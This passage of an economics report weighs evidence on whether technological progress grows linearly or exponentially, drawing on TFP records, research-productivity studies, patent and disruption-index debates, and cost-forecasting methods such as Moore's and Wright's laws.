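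Under this formula, additive TFP growth therefore allows living standards to rise by ever larger amounts, but not exponentially, because the percentage growth of output per hour still falls towards zero. Capital alone could sustain exponential growth only if it did not have diminishing returns, a possibility that matters in models where machines take over human work.

Other economists put technology inside the labour term and write $Y = K^{\alpha}(ZL)^{1-\alpha}$. The same data then give $Z = A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which curves upward if $A$ is a straight line. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the American record looks linear, but it cannot turn the record into a steady exponential, because raising an exponential to a power changes only its growth rate.

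Measured TFP growth also depends on how education is counted. The economist John Fernald counts better-educated workers as additional labour, which removes their contribution from TFP. Philippon acknowledges that this version slows late in the record, even relative to linear growth. Philippon's main series does not make this adjustment, so its equal increments include gains from schooling as well as from technology.

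### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

Productivity has not grown by a constant increment over several centuries. Philippon built a longer record from British data before 1930 and American data afterwards, and fitted straight lines to it with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He found no growth before 1650. The percentages below are calculated from his increments.

| Period | Yearly increment (1930 level = 1) | Growth a year, start to end | Average growth a year |
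|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% to 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% to 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1930–2019 | 0.0418 | 4.2% to 0.9% | 1.7% |

Within each period the percentage growth rate falls, but the average rate rises from one period to the next. Growth has therefore accelerated over centuries, and a smooth curve through the whole record would be steeper than an exponential at its recent end. The additive model describes growth between breaks but does not predict when the next break will come or how large it will be.

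Philippon associates the breaks with general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that change many industries at once. He found only one break in American data since 1890, in 1930, so computers have not yet produced one. If AI did, a forecast that extended the present line would miss it, just as a forecast made in the 1920s with either model would have missed the 1930 break.

The earlier breaks are less certain. Philippon had no suitable figures for hours worked, so he estimated TFP from British income per person, using what he called "heroic assumptions". Longer working hours could therefore look like technical progress, which might explain why growth appears to start in 1650, before the Industrial Revolution. The ninefold jump in 1930 also coincides with his switch from British to US data. In the US-only data of Jones and colleagues, the increment rises only about three-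 or fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

Breaks also make a model more flexible, and enough short lines can follow any curve. To address this, Jones and colleagues compared the models twice, first with two breaks in each, then with one in the additive model and two in the exponential. By the end of the sample, the additive model performed better in both comparisons. But the tests only use data from 1890 onward, so they don't show that productivity followed straight lines in earlier centuries.

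### Gordon's comparison of periods

The economist Robert Gordon agrees that American productivity grew unusually fast in the middle of the twentieth century, but he attributes the growth to what people had invented. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and medicine changed almost every part of life, whereas computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. By his figures, output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014, and TFP grew about a third as fast in the later period as in the earlier one.

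Much of the progress came between 1928 and 1950, decades after the original inventions. As Philippon reports, Gordon attributes the delay to follow-on inventions, such as better piston-engined aircraft and machinery that used much more horsepower and electricity. A supporter of computers or AI could cite the same delay to argue that the largest effects of these technologies are still to come. Gordon replies that computers have already had their boom, in the decade of faster growth from 1994 to 2004.

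When TFP grows by equal increments, its percentage growth rate falls, which can account for part of the contrast Gordon finds between the periods before and after 1970. Philippon's line, with its break in 1930, implies TFP growth of 2.1 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.2 percent from 1970 to 2014. The later rate is 58 percent of the earlier one, while in Gordon's data it is about a third. One reason for the difference is that Gordon, like Fernald, separates the effect of education from TFP.

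The two economists also mean different things by a slowdown. Gordon compares percentage growth rates, which were clearly lower in the computer age. Philippon compares the absolute amounts added, which in the United States were slightly larger after 1990 than before. Neither comparison shows a burst of productivity resembling the exponential growth of computing power.

### Uncounted digital output

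Perhaps the gains from digital technology are real but missing from the statistics. Measured output counts what people pay for, so a free phone map can lower it by replacing a paper map people used to buy. Statisticians can also underestimate quality improvements, and official price indexes showed much slower improvement in computers than Nordhaus estimated.

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the statistics miss more growth than they used to. If they had always missed half a percentage point of growth, true growth would have been higher throughout but would have slowed by the same amount. Gordon argues that the statistics also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, including indoor plumbing, electric light and medicines that kept children alive.

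Investment in software can temporarily distort measured productivity. Employees who write software, reorganise a company or learn a new system produce something of lasting value, but statisticians may not count it as output. Measured productivity is then too low during the investment, and it can be too high later, when the uncounted capital helps raise output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

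The International Productivity Monitor (2026) summarises a study of the J-curve in five advanced economies, which found that standard measures may understate American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year. Adding the full 1.6 points to the 0.8 percent growth measured in 2025 would triple it. The study found much smaller effects in Europe and Japan, where Philippon's increments fell most, so uncounted software investment is unlikely to explain their slowdown.

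### American productivity up to 2026

Yearly TFP growth varies too much to show a new trend. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, lists growth of 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The average is 1.3 percent for 2021 to 2025 but 0.7 percent for 2022 to 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output rose by 2.6 percent in 2025 and the combined input of labour and capital rose by 1.7 percent, so most of the output growth came from using more labour and capital.

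Labour productivity, or output per hour, looks stronger. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

These quarterly figures change substantially as better data arrive. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, put the second-quarter figure at 1.4 percent, and the Bureau later raised it to 2.1. The third-quarter figure may also rise. After it was published, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of that quarter's economic growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent,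 according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues against crediting AI with recent productivity gains. Output per hour can rise simply because companies let surplus workers go. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that corrects for how hard companies work their existing staff and equipment. It rose by only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent.

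CSIS also compared industries and found that none of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted where productivity accelerated after 2022 or where growth in hours slowed. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. These results make a large effect of AI by 2024 unlikely, but the industry data end that year and cannot show an effect that began later.

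In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. CSIS attributes the recent productivity gains, by contrast, to falling hours worked. The third quarter of 2026 looks somewhat more like the 1990s, since output rose at an annualised 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent. But one quarter is too short to establish a boom, and economists still only hope for large productivity gains from AI spending, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

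Forecasters have nevertheless become more optimistic. Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, reports that the median ten-year forecast for productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. Extending Philippon's line, and allowing for the capital that growth would attract, gives about 1.2 percent a year. The 2023 forecast was close to this trend, but the 2026 forecast clearly departs from it. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office also began including gains from AI in its economic projections.

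Even a substantial effect of AI would take years to detect in TFP. Yearly growth from 1947 to 2019 had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, according to Philippon, and was nearly independent from one year to the next. The average over $n$ years therefore has a standard error of about $1.2/\sqrt{n}$ points. A lasting increase of half a point would take about 24 years to exceed two standard errors, one point would take about six years, and two points would take no more than two. The statistics so far can therefore be evidence against an enormous effect of AI on measured productivity, but they are compatible with no effect or a moderate one. If growth did clearly accelerate, economists would still need evidence from companies and industries to attribute the acceleration to AI.

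### Exponential computing and linear results

Computing itself offers another explanation for why its exponential growth has had such modest effects. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso compared computing power with results in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Growth in computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. But each equal improvement required multiplying the computing power by the same factor:

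$$\text{performance} = a + b\log_{10} C$$

Here $C$ is computing power and $b$ is the performance gain from a tenfold increase in $C$. If $C$ grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and so does performance. Economists more often assume a power law, under which exponential growth in an input produces exponential growth in output, though perhaps at a lower rate.

Chess shows what this means in practice. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player who is $\Delta$ points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

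$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the computing power adds 200 Elo points. A program with that advantage would score 76 percent against its earlier version. With 100 times the computing power it would be 400 points stronger and score 91 percent, and with 1,000 times it would be 600 points stronger and score 97 percent.

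How linear this looks depends on the scale. For an Elo difference of $\Delta$, the ratio of the stronger program's score to its opponent's is $10^{\Delta/400}$, so in this example each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the ratio by about 3.2. Steady Elo gains are therefore exponential gains in that ratio. Temperature forecast error, measured in degrees, doesn't have this ambiguity, so weather prediction is a better guide to practical benefits than chess.

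The shares that Thompson, Ge and Manso attribute to computing may also be too high. Computing power grew over the same decades in which programmers improved their algorithms and meteorologists gathered better data. When several causes rise together, researchers who compare them statistically can attribute the effects of one to another. Results from five fields also cannot establish why the TFP of a whole economy grew in a straight line, since much of what people produce depends little on computing.

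If the logarithmic relationship holds, though, steady progress in such fields depends on computing power continuing to grow exponentially. A chess programmer with a fixed budget who relied only on cheaper CPUs would need a tenfold increase in computing per dollar to gain those 200 points. That increase takes less than four years at the 84 percent annual growth that Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006, but 20 years at the 12 percent that Coyle and Hampton found for whole-number CPU throughput per dollar after 2015.

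## Counts of researchers, papers and patents

A technology can keep improving at the same percentage rate while each improvement takes more work. Performance records and productivity statistics don't measure that work, so some economists also count the people and money that go into research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this for several industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that research effort had risen substantially while the improvement from each unit of effort had fallen sharply.

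### Research productivity

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\dot A/A}{S}$$

Here $A$ is the level the technology has reached, $\dot A/A$ is its yearly percentage growth and $S$ is research effort. Many models of economic growth treat the ratio of $\dot A/A$ to $S$ as constant. If it were, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth for ever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

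To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues usually divide research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a budget grows tenfold while graduates' pay grows fivefold, effort has doubled. Less talented researchers earn less, so they add less to the total than they would to a headcount.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuously compounded rate of 35 percent a year. Meanwhile, the research effort of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment suppliers grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of counting chip research spending give factors between 8 and 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but this greatly exaggerates the rise in the industry's effort because Intel did only 0.4 percent of its research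 in 1971.

| Field and measure of progress | Years | Effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, growth in transistor count | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn, growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybeans, growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat, growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton, growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs, yearly approvals | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
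| Cancer, years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
| Heart disease, years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| US economy, TFP growth | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity falls by a factor of 12 for corn, rather than 52, and rises by about two thirds for cotton.

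For diseases, they calculate the years of life saved by multiplying the disease's share of all deaths by the years of life each victim loses and by the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease caused a fifth of deaths and shortened each victim's life by 10 years, a 5 percent fall in its death rate would save 100 years of life per 1,000 people. For cancer, the figure peaked at slightly over 100 around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s. They had no spending figures for each disease, so they measured research effort by the number of clinical trials. If they count all published papers on cancer instead, research productivity falls by a factor of only 1.2.

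The table shows that research productivity fell by a factor of 41 for the economy as a whole. If technologies such as steam engines and chips each get harder to improve, inventors have not made up for it by moving to new fields. Research productivity also fell within individual products in nearly every case examined, so growth in the number of products cannot fully explain the economy-wide decline.

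Measured research productivity for the economy fell 41-fold, mostly because research effort, the denominator, grew 23-fold. TFP growth slowed by a factor of less than 2. Research aimed at anything other than the measured output therefore lowers measured productivity. For example, a chip engineer who cuts power consumption without adding transistors raises $S$ but leaves $\dot A/A$ unchanged.

### How a steady exponential hides rising effort

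Suppose research productivity falls as the technology advances:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta S A^{-\beta}$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the initial rate of progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For $A$ to grow at a steady rate $g$, effort has to grow at the rate $\beta g$. Effort on chips grew by 6.8 percent a year and transistor counts by 35 percent, so $\beta$ is about 0.2.

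This makes it possible to estimate what would have happened without the extra researchers. If effort had stayed at its initial level, the transistor count would have grown by a factor of

$$(1 + \beta g t)^{1/\beta}$$

after $t$ years, where $g$ is the initial growth rate. With $\beta = 0.2$, $g = 0.35$ and $t = 43$, that is about a thousandfold. The actual increase from 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, was about three million-fold. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight. On a logarithmic chart the real record is a straight line, and nothing in the line reveals that 18 times as many researchers were holding it straight.

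Research productivity for chips fell slowly relative to how much chips improved, by about 13 percent for each doubling of the transistor count. Research productivity for seeds fell by about 6 percent a year, similar to the yearly decline for chips, but crop yields grew by only 1.5 percent a year, which makes $\beta$ about 4. At that value, each doubling of yields lowers research productivity by 94 percent. The yearly declines are similar because chips went through more than 21 doublings while crops went through about one.

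If $\beta$ is above zero, exponential progress needs exponentially growing effort. Research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, but no country can keep doubling the share of its people who do research every decade for long. In the long run, the growth rate therefore depends on population growth, unless something other than people, such as AI, can do the research.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

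Bloom and colleagues measure most progress in percentages, so a technology that gains the same absolute amount every year appears to be slowing. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

Measuring growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages reverses the result for chips. The number of transistors on a chip rose three million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort added about 160,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Crop yields only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so counting bushels instead of percentages would change the result by a factor of about two, much less than the 52-fold fall in research productivity for corn seed. For the economy, if TFP has risen by equal amounts since 1930, as Philippon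 argues, the amount gained per unit of effort still fell about 23-fold.

Bloom and colleagues measure some research output in years of life saved and numbers of new drugs, because percentage growth fits these cases badly. American life expectancy at birth, for example, has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and the highest national life expectancy for women has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Research productivity also fell when measured by years of life saved and by new drugs.

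With $\beta = 1$ in the model, constant research effort adds a constant amount each year, so a stable research workforce would be enough to explain straight-line growth. But American research effort has grown enormously, so even steady additive growth has required more and more input. The percentage version of the model is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to extend an exponential, because they can use it to calculate how fast effort must grow to keep the curve going.

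### Patents per research dollar

Growth per unit of research effort can fall because research produces fewer ideas or because those ideas raise productivity less, for instance when nobody adopts an invention. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues treat patents as ideas and test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still accompany growth. They linked patents to US Census Bureau records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

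Average patents per research dollar rose over the period. Earlier economists had found a decline, as do Fort and colleagues when they look only at publicly listed companies. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose in both groups. According to Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

Each firm's patenting also became more responsive to its own research spending. The elasticity, the percentage change in patents that accompanies a 1 percent change in spending, rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Doubling a firm's research budget therefore corresponds to about 20 percent more patents at the start of the period and about 39 percent more at the end. These are correlations, and even the later one implies strongly diminishing returns within a firm. Fort and colleagues also tested whether patenting had declined for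 all firms at once, after allowing for their research, and found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the test.

Firms whose stock of patents grew faster tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. But the growth that patents do not account for declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

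Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding good firms. An economy's productivity is an average weighted by market share. If a firm with a productivity of 200 has 60 percent of a market and a firm with 100 has the rest, the average is 160. If the better firm's share falls to 50 percent, the average drops to 150, although neither firm has changed. Asterisk cites evidence that American market shares have shifted toward less productive firms. It also notes that the average patent now adds less to its owner's stock-market value, which could mean either that good inventions earn smaller rewards or that the inventions are smaller.

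Another Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, supports part of this account. In American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the return on research rose sharply, but its results also seem to have become obsolete faster as rivals overtook them. Research can therefore be very profitable for each firm without making the whole industry grow faster.

The two sides conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues relate percentage growth in a firm's patent stock to percentage growth in its sales per worker. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones for its stock to grow by 10 percent, and a firm with 1,000 needs 100. If the link between the percentages is stable, each additional patent contributes less growth as the stock gets larger. A firm that pays about the same for each patent must then keep increasing its spending to grow at the same rate, which is close to what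 Bloom and colleagues measured. Fort and colleagues do have strong evidence against the simpler claim that a research dollar buys fewer inventions than it used to. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find.

### The growth in papers

The number of scientific papers has grown much faster than the results they are supposed to produce. Bloom and colleagues found that yearly publications on cancer in PubMed, a database of medical research, rose 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, or 4 percent a year, doubling about every 17 years. Reports of clinical trials on cancer rose 14-fold. Papers on breast cancer rose 5.9-fold over the same years, and papers on heart disease rose 5.1-fold between 1968 and 2011.

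All of these counts grew exponentially. Bloom and colleagues treat them as inputs to research rather than as a measure of discovery, so they don't take the growth as proof that science is accelerating. By their measure, a clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one year in 2006.

The number of papers can also grow with hardly any research behind it. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, describe very rapid growth over three years in papers that analyse publicly available health data, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. A count of papers is good evidence of how much researchers write and which subjects attract them. But a paper on a new treatment adds no more to the count than the hundredth analysis of the same survey,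 so researchers have tried to score each paper by how later authors used it.

### The disruption index

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become less "disruptive" over several decades. They used the CD index, which measures whether later work cites a paper together with the earlier research it built on or cites it alone. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula:

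$$CD_5 = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

| Symbol | Papers counted in the five years after publication |
|---|---|
| $N_F$ | Those that cite the paper but none of its references |
| $N_B$ | Those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references |
| $N_R$ | Those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper |

If 10 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 4 cite both and 6 cite only the references, the index is $(10-4)/20$, or 0.3. The index ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper but none of its references.

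A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anybody cites it, because $N_B$ and $N_R$ are then zero. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the 2023 study's data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the study's charts of the scores, though the analysis still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

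They then checked the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents that databases listed with no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. If such errors have become rarer, the average score would have fallen even if scientists had not changed. For example, if the share of papers with missing references dropped from 10 to 2 percent and all other papers averaged zero, the average would fall by 0.08.

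*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports that the average paper scores 0.040 and that 4.3 percent of papers score exactly 1. Those papers alone would contribute 0.043 to the average, so if both figures describe the same data, all the other papers together average about zero. For patents, the average is 0.123, and the entries that score 1 contribute only 0.049. This may be why removing the entries that score 1 affects the trend in papers more than the trend in patents.

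### The reply and other criticisms

*Nature* published the criticism and a reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had become more cautious, claiming in the published title that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for entries without references, to their original data. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They compare the fall for papers to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize, which scores 0.131. They also note that the critics' results table contains significant declines.

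Their other main objection concerns SciSciNet, a free database that the critics used for part of their work. It has about three times as many entries without references as the Web of Science, the subscription database behind the 2023 study. A fifth of the entries that Park and colleagues could check were not research but items that would not normally cite anything, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the correct references for 45 of them. The hand check is therefore weak evidence of errors in the original study's data. However, Holst and colleagues also found that the decline for papers almost disappeared when they removed the top scores from the Web of Science data.

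Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large fall. When Park and colleagues excluded every paper without references, the average paper dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, more than the change in the share of women on research teams. But most scores lie close together, so a small change in the index can be a big change in rank. They report that a difference of 0.082 on a scale from −1 to 1 separates the median paper from the 93rd percentile. Statistical significance doesn't help much, because with tens of millions of papers even a trivial decline is significant.

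Longer reference lists could also lower the index. If a paper cites 50 earlier works instead of 10, later authors are more likely to cite at least one of them, which raises $N_B$ and $N_R$. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this biases the long-term trend. Their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. For patents, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that many citations were missing from the original data. When these are restored, measured disruption rises over time in several fields central to information technology, according to the 2024 preprint of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*.

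A high disruption score may not mean much in some fields. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and 13 co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or groups of researchers who ignore one another.

Park and colleagues reply that nearly 100 studies have found falling disruptiveness, some without using citations. They add that several studies found it rising in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which a purely mechanical decline would not explain. Studies that use the same index can share its defects, so those that don't use citations are stronger evidence. The evidence that average disruptiveness has fallen is fairly good, but the size of the fall is still in doubt. Even a large fall need not mean fewer breakthroughs, because if the number of papers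 doubles while the share of disruptive ones halves, the number of disruptive papers stays the same. INSEAD, Park's business school, describes the 2023 result as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature.

### Waves of breakthrough patents

Patent citations are of little use for older inventions, because the US patent office did not record them consistently until after 1947, according to the American Economic Association. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of patents instead, which allowed them to start in 1840. A patent scores highly if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, a sign that it was new and that others built on it. The highest-scoring patents, which count as breakthroughs, include those for the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen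 food.

The number of breakthroughs rises and falls in waves. Electricity and transport dominated in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communication after 1980. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic* lists the telephone (1876), the internal combustion engine (1877) and the light bulb (1880) among late nineteenth-century breakthroughs.

This record shows waves rather than steady exponential growth or steady decline. The wave of the 1920s and 1930s coincides with the break that Philippon found in American TFP around 1930, but the wave after 1980 has no matching break. Fort and colleagues would expect roughly this pattern if inventions continued and other things held growth back. In their data, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, while the share held by firms in information,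 management and professional services reached 66 percent.

The recent wave also overlaps with the period in which Park and colleagues found patents becoming less disruptive. Both findings could be true if the number of breakthroughs rose while ordinary patents multiplied faster. But comparing patents' text can mislead when a new industry settles on a shared vocabulary, because patents that introduce it will resemble later ones whether or not they contributed much. Software may be especially prone to this problem. The method also needs later patents for comparison, so identifying a breakthrough takes years, and a wave that began in the 2020s would still be hard to see.

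## Tests of past extrapolations

A curve that fits past data closely may still predict badly, so researchers test forecasting methods by hindcasting. They choose a past date, fit a curve using only the data available by then, and compare its forecast with what happened.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran this test in 2013 on the 62 cost records described earlier. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) repeats their conclusion that Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, and that Moore's law, which uses only time, was nearly as accurate. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still describes these two laws as the best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs, after tests on about 60 technologies.

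Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that Wright's law and Moore's law performed similarly on 51 products and technologies, and explained why. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 7.2 percent a year, a constant yearly rate as in Moore's law. In general, if $r$ is the yearly growth of the logarithm of cumulative production and $\omega$ is the change in log cost per unit of log cumulative production, cost follows Moore's law, with log cost changing by $\omega r$ a year. Production of most technologies in the sample grew smoothly enough for the two laws to give nearly the same forecast.

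The test also slightly favoured Wright's law, because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Wright's law and Moore's law, a simple exponential trend over time, can be told apart only when production swings widely, as it did in the Second World War. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, a study of wartime production indicates that extra demand did lower prices, but that the two laws had about the same predictive power. For an ordinary ten-year forecast, Moore's law is therefore about as accurate as Wright's law, and it needs no production figures.

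### A random walk with drift

Forecasters usually fit Moore's law by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of all past costs. If the latest cost is far above the line, this method assumes that it will soon return. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that shocks are permanent and that progress continues from wherever cost now stands:

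$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift, which is negative if cost is falling, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest value of $y_t$ and adds $\tau$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs in between cancel out.

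The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will accumulate, which contributes $K^2\tau$ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the $\tau$ years, which contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together they give

$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Forecasters don't know $K$ either and have to estimate it from the same record. If they measure the error in units of their estimate, $\hat K$, the expected squared error becomes

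$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The extra factor is 2 for a record with five yearly changes but only 1.07 for one with 33.

When the forecast horizon $\tau$ equals the number of past changes $m$, future shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error. At longer horizons the drift error contributes more, so a forecast over a period longer than the record depends mainly on how accurately the trend was estimated. With five past changes and a ten-year horizon, the drift error accounts for two thirds of the variance.

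Measuring errors in units of $\hat K$ puts volatile and steady technologies on the same scale, which let Farmer and Lafond pool 53 of them. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allows. One year's shock tended to carry over into the next, so they extended the model with a parameter $\theta$ for the strength of this carry-over:

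$$\text{variance} = K^2\,\frac{(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\,(1 + A/m)}{1+\theta^2}$$

Here $A$ stands for $\tau + \tau^2/m$, and setting $\theta$ to zero restores the simpler formula. A $\theta$ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon, but it was chosen to do so, and averaging the estimates from individual records gave only 0.25. The higher value may be compensating for other faults in the model, though such short records are poor evidence about $\theta$.

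### Ten-year forecasts with error bands

Farmer and Lafond applied the extended model to solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. For a forecast of 2023, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The central forecast is $0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 10}$, or 30 cents per watt.
2. The term $\tau + \tau^2/m$ is $10 + 100/33$, or 13.0.
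3. Without carry-over, the standard deviation of the log error is $0.15\sqrt{13.0}$, or 0.54. With $\theta = 0.63$ it is 0.73.
4. Two standard deviations are 1.46, and $e^{1.46}$ is 4.3, so the 95 percent band runs from 30 cents divided by 4.3 to 30 cents times 4.3, or from 7 cents to 1.29 dollars.

The band is wide enough to include a price rise. The model gives about an 8 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2023 as in 2013. The chance falls to 5 percent for 2030, even though the band is wider, because seventeen years of expected price decline outweigh the added uncertainty.

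The same calculation gives very different results for faster and slower technologies. Each forecast in the table starts from the end of the technology's record and uses the rounded values that Farmer and Lafond report.

| Technology | Drift | $K$ | Central ten-year forecast | 95 percent band | Chance that cost does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148 times cheaper | 15 to 1,480 times cheaper | almost none |
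| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7 times cheaper | 12 times cheaper to 1.6 times dearer | 8% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2 times cheaper | 2.6 times cheaper to 1.8 times dearer | 30% |

Across all 53 technologies, $K$ rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. A forecast for a fast-improving technology can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten and still correctly predict a large fall in costs. For a slow-improving technology, the possible error is smaller, but it is uncertain whether costs will fall at all.

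Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as the forecasts used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, as expected if each technology's rate of cost decline stays fairly constant. At long horizons, costs fell slightly less than forecast. The difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years, and few records were long enough to check beyond that. The hindcasts therefore support extending a steady exponential for about a decade, with a wide margin of error, and suggest some caution about the second decade.

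### Technologies missing from the cost records

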